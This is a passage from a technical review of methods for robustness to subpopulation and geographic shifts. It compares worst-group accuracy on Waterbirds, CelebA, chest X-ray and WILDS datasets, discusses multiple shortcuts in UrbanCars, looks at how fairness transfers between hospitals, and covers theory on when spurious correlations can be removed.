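*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) reports the highest worst-region accuracy found for FMoW, 55.8%. Its model uses each image's coordinates as well as the image itself, and beat the previous best on the WILDS leaderboard by four points. ERM alone scored 47.6% in the same experiments, up from 32.3% in 2020, so roughly two-thirds of the improvement since then comes from changes that also help ordinary training, and a third from the paper's method. The model's average accuracy was 66.6%, about 11 points higher than in its worst region. *Proposal2Adapter* (2026), which adjusts a model to each new source of images using a few examples, reports a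 lower worst-region accuracy of 46.5%.

### Poverty maps and household objects

PovertyMap also uses satellite images, but the model predicts a number instead of a class. That number is the average household wealth of a village, as measured by surveys of what people own. The data cover 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. Wealth surveys are expensive, and in most African countries at least four years pass between them, so there is a real need to predict wealth in countries without survey data. Koh and colleagues randomly divided the countries into training, validation and test sets in five different ways.

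The score is the correlation between predicted and measured wealth, where 1 would be perfect. ERM reached 0.78 over all villages in the new countries, but much of that comes from distinguishing towns from countryside, since towns are richer. When urban and rural areas were scored separately, the lower correlation, usually the rural one, was only 0.45. Crasto and Rolf raised it to 0.57. *Proposal2Adapter* reports 0.58, but for only one of the five divisions of countries, so the two figures are not comparable.

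Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The task is to name the object, and the groups are regions. Bell and colleagues used it as their real-world test of whether results on other benchmarks could guide the choice of method. The differences between regions arise naturally from how people live.

### New datasets in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers still use the older datasets. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), for example, uses Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments, Camelyon17 and FMoW. Newer datasets mostly add group labels to existing images.

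Crasto and Rolf made two realistic datasets. iNat-Biomes groups photographs of 8,142 species by biome, using each photograph's coordinates and a map of the world's ecological regions. They discarded the roughly one-tenth of images that fell in no biome. ERM's accuracy was 58.8% on average and 53.1% in the worst biome. The other dataset divides Flickr photographs taken in the United States into urban and rural. ERM's accuracy on it was 50.7% on average and 48.1% in the worse group. The urban–rural division is real but makes little difference to the classifier's accuracy, so realistic groups are not necessarily difficult.

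*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* studies medical shortcuts using ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs with 19,124 training images. Some images show coloured patches, a by-product of how the photographs were taken. The patches appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a classifier can learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless. Like Waterbirds, ISIC has two classes and one obvious shortcut, but its correlation is genuine and a mistake could mean a missed cancer.

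*Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset of 100,000 face images in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Sixty-six paid annotators labelled gender, race, age and a dozen other attributes. At least three people labelled each image, and the majority decided the label. The labelling is much better documented than CelebA's, although 30,000 of the photographs come from CelebA.

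The resulting shifts are probably not realistic, though Lin and colleagues call them that, because few systems are trained on photographs of celebrities and then applied to cartoon characters. Koh and colleagues had already made the same criticism of older benchmarks that combine photographs with drawings, whose shifts they considered more drastic than those likely to arise in use.

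## Do methods that do well on Waterbirds do well on realistic data?

Some do, but a high score on Waterbirds is a poor predictor of which ones. The best evidence comes from SubpopBench, in which Yang and colleagues ran the same methods on Waterbirds and 11 other datasets. Without attribute labels, DFR scored more than 11 points higher than any other method on Waterbirds. On the eight other datasets with consistent figures, it did better than ERM on four and worse on the rest.

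### The SubpopBench comparison

The 20 methods in SubpopBench include ERM, resampling, reweighting, Group DRO, JTT, DFR and CRT, as well as some that blend training examples or change the loss function to favour rare classes. For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained with the best one using three random seeds. They did this with and without attribute labels, training more than 10,000 models in total. ERM got as much tuning as the other methods, which is not guaranteed when the inventors of a new method run the comparison.

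The table shows the worst-group accuracy of ERM and of the best method on each dataset. "No labels" means no attribute labels in either the training or validation data, and "labels" means attribute labels in both.

| Dataset | Shifts present | ERM, no labels | Best, no labels | ERM, labels | Best, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 89.0% | 69.1% | 91.0% |
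| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 74.1% | 62.6% | 90.4% |
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1% | 85.1% | 82.6% | 85.9% |
| CheXpert | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 75.8% | 50.2% | 76.0% |
| CivilComments | Attribute and class imbalance | 63.2% | 68.6% | 63.7% | 73.7% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 66.8% | 66.8% | 76.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.7% | 68.9% | 74.4% |
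| NICO++ | Attribute and class imbalance, attribute generalisation | 35.0% | 38.0% | 37.6% | 43.3% |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalisation | 76.8% | 78.2% | 81.0% | 82.4% |

The figures with labels are optimistic for every method, because Yang and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best test scores. ImageNetBG has no attribute labels, yet ERM scored 76.8% on it in one condition and 81.0% in the other, probably because the two conditions used different ways of choosing settings.

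Three datasets are missing because SubpopBench's summary figures for them conflict with its detailed results. With labels, ERM's summary score on Living17 is 28.2%, which is its average accuracy; its worst-group accuracy in the detailed results is 8.7%. The summary and detailed scores are 83.1% and 18.7% on MIMICNotes, and 50.1% and 0% on CXRMultisite.

Without labels, the gains over ERM range from 0.1 points on MIMIC-CXR to 34.1 on CheXpert. The smallest gains may be due to chance, since the best of 16 other methods will usually beat ERM by a little even if none of them works. On NICO++, ERM and DFR differed by three points, but each method's score had a standard deviation of about four points between runs.

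Some realistic datasets show large gains, and CheXpert's is larger than Waterbirds'. In the detailed results for MIMICNotes, with labels, worst-group accuracy rose from 18.7% with ERM to 73.1% with the best method. But realism does not explain which datasets benefit. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR both consist of real chest X-rays, with the same task and attributes, yet their gains are at opposite ends of the range.

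### Which shifts respond to current methods?

The two X-ray datasets differ mainly in class imbalance. About 90% of CheXpert's images belong to one class, compared with about 60% of MIMIC-CXR's. An ERM model can do well on average on CheXpert by favouring the common class. Rebalancing the classes corrects this without any information about race or gender, but there is much less to correct in MIMIC-CXR.

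Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting each network into the layers that extract features and the last layer, which uses them to predict a class. They trained each part either normally or on rebalanced data. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets where each type of shift dominates.

| Type of shift | Rebalancing the features | Rebalancing the last layer |
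|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

A network trained on data with a spurious correlation has usually learned features of the object as well as the background, so retraining its last layer can reduce the weight given to the background. Class imbalance also mostly affects the last layer, which learns to favour common classes. DFR and CRT retrain only that layer, which is why they do well on datasets with either problem.

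Attribute imbalance is harder to correct this way because a network that has seen few patients of some kind may never have learned the features needed to classify them, and reweighting existing features can't add the missing ones. Rebalancing the features helps, but only by 1.1 points. Neither approach beat ERM under attribute generalisation.

From these results, Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods have made progress on spurious correlations and class imbalance but not on the other two types of shift. For attribute imbalance, this conclusion is too pessimistic when group labels are available. With them, Group DRO improved on ERM by 5.5 points on MIMIC-CXR and by 9.2 on MultiNLI. Without them, Group DRO uses classes in place of groups, and it did slightly worse than ERM on both datasets.

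Waterbirds is also an extreme case of the kind of shift that responds best. Yang and colleagues measure the link between attribute $A$ and class $Y$ by normalised mutual information,

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

where $I(A;Y)$ is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the class, and $H$ is the uncertainty about each on its own. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. Waterbirds scores 0.67. The next highest are MetaShift and CXRMultisite at 0.13 and CelebA at 0.11, and no other dataset with attribute labels exceeds 0.04. A method that does nothing except break a strong correlation has a lot to gain on Waterbirds and little to gain almost anywhere else.

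DFR has another advantage on Waterbirds, even in the condition without group labels. Each class in the Waterbirds validation set is split evenly between backgrounds, so balancing the set by class also balances it by group, and DFR gets most of the benefit of group labels without having any. CelebA's validation set has no such balance. Without group labels, DFR's worst-group accuracy fell by only two points on Waterbirds, from 91.0% to 89.0%, but by almost 17 on CelebA, from 90.4% to 73.7%. Much of DFR's lead on Waterbirds probably comes from how the dataset was built, and a hospital with a skewed validation set should not expect the same lead.

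CRT, by contrast, was almost 13 points behind DFR on Waterbirds without labels, but ahead of it on CivilComments, MultiNLI, MetaShift, MIMIC-CXR and ImageNetBG. Anyone choosing between them by Waterbirds score would have picked the worse method for the other five datasets.

### Why DFR is both first and second-worst on NICO++

Bell and colleagues used SubpopBench's published scores to test whether methods that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. For each pair of datasets, they calculated the correlation between the methods' worst-group accuracies. The correlation was only mildly positive between Waterbirds and CelebA, and it was negative between Waterbirds and NICO++. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second-worst on NICO++.

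In SubpopBench's main results, DFR has the highest score on NICO++, at 38.0%, but those are the results without attribute labels. Bell and colleagues used the results with attribute labels, in which DFR scored 23.7% and only a variant of CRT did worse, at 23.3%.

So DFR did much worse when it had more information. The choice of settings cannot explain this, because choosing them by test scores should have raised DFR's result in the condition with group labels. The likely cause is how DFR balances its data. With group labels, it can take no more images from each of the 360 groups in NICO++ than the smallest group has, and no group has more than 25 validation images. Without group labels, it balances only the 60 classes and can keep far more images.

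DFR's average accuracy supports this explanation. With labels it was 75.6% on NICO++, almost nine points below ERM, which suggests that the new last layer had too little data to learn any of the groups well. The effect was milder on CheXpert, which has 12 groups. DFR scored 75.8% there without labels and 71.7% with them. Yang and colleagues also ran DFR on NICO++ with 11 differently pretrained networks. It scored higher without labels on ten of them, and labels made no difference on the other. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) cites work on reweighting which found that exactly equal groups are not always best.

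The negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ is weak, at about −0.15 across the published scores of 19 methods. Removing DFR changes it to about +0.18. Without labels, the correlation is about +0.39 with DFR included and −0.12 with it removed, so in both conditions the sign depends on one method. A method's Waterbirds score is therefore of very little use for predicting how it will do on NICO++, and the scores do not show that success on Waterbirds leads to failure on NICO++.

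Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement in the published WILDS results, but those cover only four methods, too few for a reliable correlation. In their own experiments, which are better evidence, they gave every method attribute labels and chose settings by validation scores instead of test scores. The best method on Waterbirds was now LISA, which trains on blends of examples from different groups. On NICO++ it was focal loss, which reduces the influence of examples that the model already classifies well.

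A change of winner does not always mean much, though. Bell and colleagues also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and reweighting beat LISA on it. The two benchmarks are nearly identical in design, and reweighting was only 0.3 points behind LISA on Waterbirds. It makes more sense to look for methods that avoid doing badly. Across their benchmarks, CRT, reweighting, resampling and Group DRO combined high typical scores with little variation. All four are fairly simple, and none was the best on Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues also propose a statistic, K, for finding the benchmark closest to a given problem.

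### The cost in precision

Worst-group accuracy can rise while a model becomes less useful. In most of these datasets, it measures the share of a class's members that the model correctly identifies within each group, but not precision, which is how often the model is right when it predicts a given class. Yang and colleagues found that methods with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, the lowest precision of any class. The table compares ERM with one strong method per dataset, all with attribute labels.

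| Dataset | Method | Worst-group accuracy, ERM → method | Worst-case precision, ERM → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | DFR | 69.1% → 91.0% | 60.7% → 77.5% |
| CelebA | DFR | 62.6% → 90.4% | 76.4% → 63.2% |
| CivilComments | Group DRO | 63.7% → 70.6% | 57.8% → 49.6% |
| MIMIC-CXR | Group DRO | 68.9% → 74.4% | 71.1% → 68.7% |
| MIMICNotes | Group DRO | 18.7% → 72.6% | 63.1% → 25.7% |
| CheXpert | Group DRO | 50.2% → 74.5% | 37.6% → 28.3% |

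The trade-off comes from class imbalance. Suppose the rarer class makes up a share $\pi$ of the data, and the model correctly identifies a fraction $r$ of that class and a fraction $c$ of the common one. Its precision on the rarer class is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)(1-c)}$$

Making the model predict the rare class more often raises $r$ and lowers $c$. When $\pi$ is small, the common class is so much larger that even a slight fall in $c$ produces many false predictions.

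In CheXpert, the rare class is healthy patients, at about 10% of X-rays. SubpopBench's published averages imply that, for every 1,000 X-rays, ERM would correctly clear roughly 55 of the 100 healthy patients and wrongly clear about 86 of the 900 ill ones. Group DRO would correctly clear roughly 79 healthy patients but wrongly clear about 190 ill ones. It therefore wrongly clears more than twice as many ill patients as ERM, despite having much better worst-group accuracy. Its average accuracy is also lower, at 78.9% compared with 86.9%.

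The more even error rates may be worth this trade if a doctor checks every X-ray anyway. If the model's output is used to choose which X-rays nobody looks at, ERM is safer, though still risky.

Waterbirds is an exception to the trade-off that Yang and colleagues call fundamental. DFR improved both measures there and raised average accuracy from 84.1% to 92.3%. The Waterbirds test set breaks the link between bird and background, so a model that stops relying on the background gets more of both classes right. Researchers who develop a method on Waterbirds may therefore never see the trade-off it makes on medical data. They may also miss a decline in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The average mismatch fell from 12.9 to 7.1 points with DFR on Waterbirds, but rose from 8.6 to 21.1 with Group DRO on CheXpert.

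### Do newer methods change the picture?

The broadest recent test is in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025). Like DFR, its method replaces only the last layer of an ERM network, but with 15 small classifiers trained in turn. Each classifier has one point per class in the feature space, called a prototype, and assigns an image to the class with the nearest prototype. To help the classifiers pick up different features, the method trains each on a different random sample and penalizes prototypes of the same class for being close together. The final prediction averages all 15.

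To and colleagues tested it on nine of SubpopBench's datasets. They also trained a stronger version of ERM, with more passes through the data and, for images, random crops and flips. These are the worst-group accuracies without attribute labels on eight of the nine:

| Dataset | SubpopBench's ERM | Stronger ERM | Stronger ERM with prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 77.9% | 94.1% |
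| CelebA | 57.6% | 66.5% | 84.6% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| CheXpert | 41.7% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 66.5% | 70.9% |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8% | 86.4% | 88.1% |
| NICO++ | 35.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The stronger ERM reached 75.6% on CheXpert, almost the same as SubpopBench's best method, so the 34-point gain in SubpopBench depended on a weak baseline. There were already signs of this in SubpopBench, where ERM scored 41.7%, 50.2% or 59.2% on CheXpert in different experiments with the same type of network. On ImageNetBG, too, better ordinary training added 9.6 points, while the prototypes added only 1.7.

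The earlier pattern mostly holds when the prototypes are compared with the stronger ERM baseline. They add 16 points on Waterbirds and 18 on CelebA, but the change is only −0.5 to +4.4 points on CheXpert, CivilComments, MultiNLI, MetaShift and ImageNetBG. To and colleagues did not test MIMIC-CXR, where SubpopBench found the smallest gain.

The exceptions are NICO++, with a gain of almost 17 points, and Living17, where worst-group accuracy rose from 53.3% to 63.0%. Both involve attribute generalisation, on which SubpopBench found no progress, so these may be the most important results in the paper, but they are also the least certain. The worst groups in NICO++ are so small that a few images can change the score a lot, and an ensemble of ordinary linear classifiers scored zero there. Living17's images come from ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet has already seen the kinds of animal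 that the test is supposed to hold out. SubpopBench avoided this by training its Living17 networks from scratch. To and colleagues describe using pretrained networks for images, and if they did so for Living17, its test subclasses were not really new to the model.

Few newer papers test as widely. *ProME* (2026), which presents another method that needs no group labels in training, uses Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and coloured digits. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares its method with 30 others on six real datasets, including census incomes, bank customers and taxi journeys. These datasets are more realistic than Waterbirds, whose images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, but they are tables rather than images. Without Waterbirds scores for the same methods, the results cannot show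 whether success on Waterbirds carries over to realistic data.

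## What do real shifts contain that Waterbirds does not?

Waterbirds has one planted shortcut, and each of its groups contains the same kinds of picture in training and testing. Real data often have several shortcuts, groups whose members change between training and testing, and sources that differ in many ways. When researchers tested these differences one at a time, methods that do well on Waterbirds often lost much of their advantage.

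### Several shortcuts at once

A model can rely on more than one shortcut, as the chest X-ray model that used both drains and ECG wires did. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study two shortcuts together. Each image shows a car in the centre of a scene, with another object to its right. The task is to classify the car as urban, such as a sedan or hatchback, or country, such as a truck or van. The backgrounds are also either urban (alleys, crosswalks) or country (forest roads, field roads), and so are the objects (fire hydrants and stop signs, or cows and horses).

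UrbanCars is semi-synthetic, like Waterbirds, and each of its two shortcuts matches the class in 95% of training images. Li and colleagues assigned the two shortcuts independently, so both match in 90.25% of the images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. In the test set, every combination is equally common.

The results were reported as drops from a method's accuracy on the training mixture, and the table converts those drops back into accuracies. "Resampling" here means discarding examples, not repeating them.

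| Method | Shortcuts with labels | Training mixture | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | 79.0% | 82.8% | 44.5% |
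| DFR | Background | 97.4% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | 78.3% | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Resampling | Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Resampling | Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Resampling | Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |

With ERM, a misleading background lowers accuracy by 15 points and a misleading object lowers it by 11, but the two together lower it by 69. This is probably because when only one of them misleads, the car and the other shortcut still indicate the correct class, whereas when both mislead, only the car does.

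The paper takes its name from the results for methods given labels for one shortcut. With background labels, Group DRO handles misleading backgrounds better than ERM does, but accuracy on images with misleading objects falls from 86.4% to 69.1%. Object labels have the opposite effect. This happens because, when groups are defined by class and background, the object still matches the class in 95% of the images in every group. A network that switches from using the background to using the object can therefore be right about 95% of the time in each group.

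Worst-group accuracy would hide this. On images where both shortcuts mislead, Group DRO with background labels scores 39.5% and ERM scores 28.4%, so Group DRO looks like a plain improvement. Li and colleagues therefore introduced separate measures for each shortcut.

Labels for both shortcuts help, but some methods still do poorly with them. DFR, which scored highest on Waterbirds in SubpopBench, reaches only 44.5% accuracy when both shortcuts are misleading, about 31 points behind Group DRO. DFR's resampling leaves only about 1% of the training images, and its accuracy on the ordinary mixture drops to 71.1%.

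Methods that infer the shortcut from a network's mistakes have a different problem, because a network doesn't learn both shortcuts at the same time. After one epoch, the ERM network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. JTT builds its list of mistakes from a briefly trained network, so its results depend on how long that network trains. When the first stage lasted one epoch, JTT relied less on the background than ERM but more on the object. When it lasted two, JTT relied more on the background and less on the object, and a misleading background lowered its accuracy by 23 points instead of 8.

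*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) reports scores for the same methods on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. JTT and Group DRO are almost level on Waterbirds, at 86.7% and 86.0%, but on UrbanCars JTT scores 55.8% and Group DRO 75.2%. Group DRO, unlike JTT, had labels for both shortcuts in training. The paper's own method also trains without group labels, and pushes one network to rely on different features from those an ordinary network uses. It scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and 71.6% on UrbanCars, so not every method without group labels does as badly as JTT when there is a second shortcut.

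The evidence that the same trade-off occurs in natural photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found a real shortcut in ImageNet, where many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to every validation image, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because it mistook other objects for cartons. They then retrained the last layer of a standard network on images with altered textures, to make it rely less on texture. The watermark's effect on accuracy for cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is three images. The effect on accuracy over all classes barely changed.

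The most successful method in the study, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each shortcut, using images in which that shortcut has been altered. It scored 90.8% on UrbanCars images where both shortcuts mislead. The method requires knowing the shortcuts in advance, which is easy for researchers who built them into the dataset but much harder for a hospital using real data.

### New members of an old group

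The case for minimising the worst-group loss assumes that the contents of each group stay the same. Jo and colleagues changed the contents of only the smallest group in three datasets. In CelebA, they used only blond men without glasses for training and tested on blond men with glasses. In Colored MNIST, they rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees. In Waterbirds, they changed the group from waterfowl to seabirds.

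The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after the change. LISA blends examples from different groups, and PDE trains first on a small balanced set and then adds more data in stages. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are deliberately wrong, so a method can be expected to score at most about 75% there.

| Method | CelebA, original | CelebA, glasses | Colored MNIST, original | Colored MNIST, rotated |
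|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 65.9% |
| PDE | 91.0% | 56.3% | 72.6% | 65.3% |
| LISA | 89.3% | 60.6% | 73.3% | 42.9% |
| DFR | 80.7% | 50.3% | 59.8% | 28.0% |
| Hierarchical DRO | 90.4% | 72.1% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

Group DRO lost almost 30 points on CelebA, but its average accuracy only changed from 92.6% to 92.4%, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data and blond men make up less than 1% of it. On Waterbirds with correct labels, Group DRO lost only 2.4 points when the species changed, so testing on Waterbirds alone would have made the problem seem minor.

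Reweighting cannot guard against such a change. Group DRO prepares a classifier for any group proportions $\beta_g$, but only if the contents of each group, $P_g$, stay as they were in training. Giving blond men a thousand times more weight only increases the influence of blond men without glasses, since the training data contain no others. The change is in effect attribute generalisation within a group, and no one could detect it from the group labels.

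Some of the 30-point loss may come from a new shortcut that Jo and colleagues introduced when they altered CelebA, rather than from unfamiliarity with glasses. They removed glasses only from the blond men, so every man with glasses in the training data has hair that isn't blond. A network could learn that a man in glasses is not blond, and that rule would be wrong for the entire test group.

Their own method, hierarchical DRO, prepares for changes within groups by altering the training examples slightly. It works on $z$, the list of features that the network passes to its last layer, and minimises

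$$\max_{\beta} \sum_g \beta_g \, \mathbb{E}_{P_g}\Big[\max_{\|z'-z\|\le \epsilon_g} \ell(z', y)\Big]$$

For each example, the inner maximum is the highest loss at any point $z'$ within a distance $\epsilon_g$ of the real features, and training reduces that loss. The distance is $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, so small groups get more protection. On CelebA with glasses, accuracy is about 12 points higher than with Group DRO but still 18 points below its level on the original data.

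Shen, Lin and Wang (2026) reran the CelebA test in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*. Their figures for Group DRO (59.2%) and hierarchical DRO (72.4%) are close to the earlier ones, but PDE did far worse than before (35.9%) and DFR did better (65.5%). The drop for Group DRO is therefore well supported, but the ranking of the other methods isn't.

They also found that a method with no protection against changes within groups can beat hierarchical DRO. Their version of Group DRO uses the validation set to train the network's features and to set how much extra weight the worst groups get. It reached 77.0% on blond men with glasses, even though the validation set had none either. Adding the protection raised this to 82.8%, but the size of that gain is uncertain because the standard deviations were three to four points over three runs.

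A similar test on CivilComments gave a clearer result. In training, the toxic comments that mentioned Black people never mentioned White people, and in the test they all mentioned both. Ordinary Group DRO scored 34.8% on the worst group and hierarchical DRO scored 40.8%, while the new version of Group DRO scored 57.9% without any protection. But its average accuracy was 79.1%, almost nine points below that of ordinary Group DRO. Better training can evidently recover much of the accuracy lost to a change within a group, but it lowers accuracy on other groups.

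### A new hospital

Moving a model to another hospital changes many things at once, including the scanners, the patients, how common each disease is and how doctors label the images. Most of the SubpopBench team later studied how these changes affect fairness. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a dataset of chest X-rays from Boston, and tested them on X-rays from other sources, including Stanford, the US National Institutes of Health, Alicante in Spain and Hanoi in Vietnam.

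The models had four tasks: detecting fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly), and recognising X-rays with no disease. For the three diseases, the fairness gap was the difference between two groups of patients in how often the model missed the disease. For the no-disease task, it was the difference in how often the model wrongly declared ill patients healthy. Patients were grouped by age, race, sex, or race and sex together.

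In Boston, the rate at which ERM models missed an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Two fairness methods, group DRO and one that removes age information from the features, could close that gap with little loss of overall performance.

This fairness did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. For each of 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the models' fairness gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere:

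| Correlation between gaps in Boston and elsewhere | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Negative | 5 |
| Positive but below 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 or higher | 8 |

The correlation between a model's fairness in Boston and its fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age. For pneumothorax with race and sex together it was −0.50, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to pick one of the less fair models elsewhere. Overall performance transferred much better, with a high correlation in every case.

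Even these figures may make the methods look better than they are, because a correlation only compares models with one another. If every gap doubled at a new hospital, the correlation would still be perfect. The evidence on race is also narrower than the number of hospitals suggests, because only one of the outside datasets, Stanford's, includes race. The results on race therefore come from a single transfer between two American hospitals.

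X-rays with no disease made up 10% of the images from Stanford, 40% from Boston and 54% from the National Institutes of Health. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the proportions of waterbirds and landbirds are almost the same in training and testing.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much demographic information each model's features contained, by freezing the features and training a new last layer to predict age, race or sex. Models whose features contained less of it were often the fairest at new hospitals. A hospital choosing a model could therefore use this measure alongside the fairness gap on its own patients, though the pattern does not always hold.

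*The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (2026), a review of models that combine several kinds of patient data, also notes that models trained at a single centre often rely on peculiarities of its scanners, patients and labelling habits, and then do poorly elsewhere. Testing for this at several outside sites is still the exception, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for people who carry out ultrasound scans.

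### Can a method always remove a spurious feature?

A feature that predicts disease in one hospital but not in another is probably spurious, so collecting data from several hospitals may help a model avoid relying on such features. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, work out mathematically when this can succeed.

They divide the features of an example into an invariant part, whose relation to the label $Y$ is the same everywhere, and a spurious part. In their main model, the spurious part in environment $e$ (a hospital, say) is

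$$X_{\text{sp}}^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)} Y + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu^{(e)}$ is the strength and direction of the spurious correlation in that environment. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, all the environments have identical distributions, and no amount of data can show which features are spurious. Suppose every hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest patients. The marks that this scanner leaves on an image will then predict illness equally well in every hospital, and nothing in the data will distinguish them from signs of disease.

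If the environments do differ, removal becomes possible once each one supplies roughly

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

examples. Here $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, $k$ the number that are invariant, $|\mathcal{E}|$ the number of environments, and $\gamma$ a measure of how much the spurious correlation varies between them. Because $\gamma$ is squared, halving the variation quadruples the number of examples needed. A few very different hospitals can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

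The variation also has to expose every spurious direction. Zhou and colleagues' general condition requires at least one more environment than there are spurious directions, so ten spurious directions would require at least eleven hospitals. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features have a simpler structure.

Even when the data contain enough information to identify the invariant features, finding them may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct cases that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate amount of data but that no fast algorithm can solve, provided that a certain search problem, finding a few predictive features hidden among many, has no fast solution. They assume this rather than derive it from a better-established problem. Their result is also a worst-case one, so it shows that such cases exist but not that ordinary datasets are among them.

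The formula for $n^*$ also makes demanding assumptions. It requires that the features follow normal distributions, that the label depends linearly on the invariant part, and that the invariant part has the same distribution in every environment. Together, these imply that the label also has the same distribution in every environment. This was not true of the hospitals that Yang and colleagues compared, where the share of X-rays with no disease ranged from 10% to 54%. The formula is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for calculating how much data a hospital needs.

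On artificial data built to fit the theory, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that a method correctly identified from 20% to 100%. The tests on Waterbirds and CelebA are less convincing, because Zhou and colleagues increased "diversity" there by reducing the shared spurious correlation from 0.9 to zero. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84%, even though ERM makes no use of differences between environments. It improved because the data no longer contained a shortcut.

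### The case for controlled data

Semi-synthetic data is still useful because it can make the cause of a failure much easier to find, as it does on UrbanCars. When a model fails on natural data, researchers often cannot find out why, as with the satellite images from Africa. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues could change the background, the object, or both while keeping everything else the same. They could show that fixing one shortcut strengthens another only because they knew what the shortcuts were and had labels for each.

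Controlled data also let researchers vary the strength of a correlation or the size of a group. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* trained models on many mixtures of the four groups in variants of Waterbirds. Many uneven mixtures matched the test accuracy of equal groups, and some exceeded it. In a simplified mathematical model with two features, the researchers calculated the accuracy for 117,649 mixtures. Equal groups scored 92.1%, and the best tenth of all mixtures scored at least 91.8%. Such experiments are much harder with CelebA because it has so few blond men.

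The weakness of the argument is that researchers control only the factors they thought of. The wrong labels in Waterbirds went unreported for years, although researchers had built the dataset themselves. Design choices can also be unrealistic. In UrbanCars, the background and the object are independent once the class is known, so for the same type of car, a cow is no more likely to appear on a field road than in an alley. Real shortcuts tend to occur together, which makes their effects harder to separate and may change how a network learns them.

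### Real text with a chosen correlation

A middle course is to leave real examples unaltered and select them so that a chosen correlation appears. CXRMultisite does this for one fixed correlation. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents software that does this for text, with the correlation set to any strength the data allow.

The link between a document's source and its label can change after a model is trained. Suppose a model learns to detect drug abuse from the notes of two clinics, one of which supplied mostly notes about drug users. The model may learn to treat that clinic's abbreviations as signs of drug abuse. If it does, and the clinic later submits all its notes, the model will overestimate how many of the clinic's patients use drugs.

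The toolkit measures the correlation by comparing how common the label $Y=1$ is in the two sources, $Z=1$ and $Z=0$:

$$\log \alpha = \log_{10} \frac{P(Y=1 \mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1 \mid Z=0)}$$

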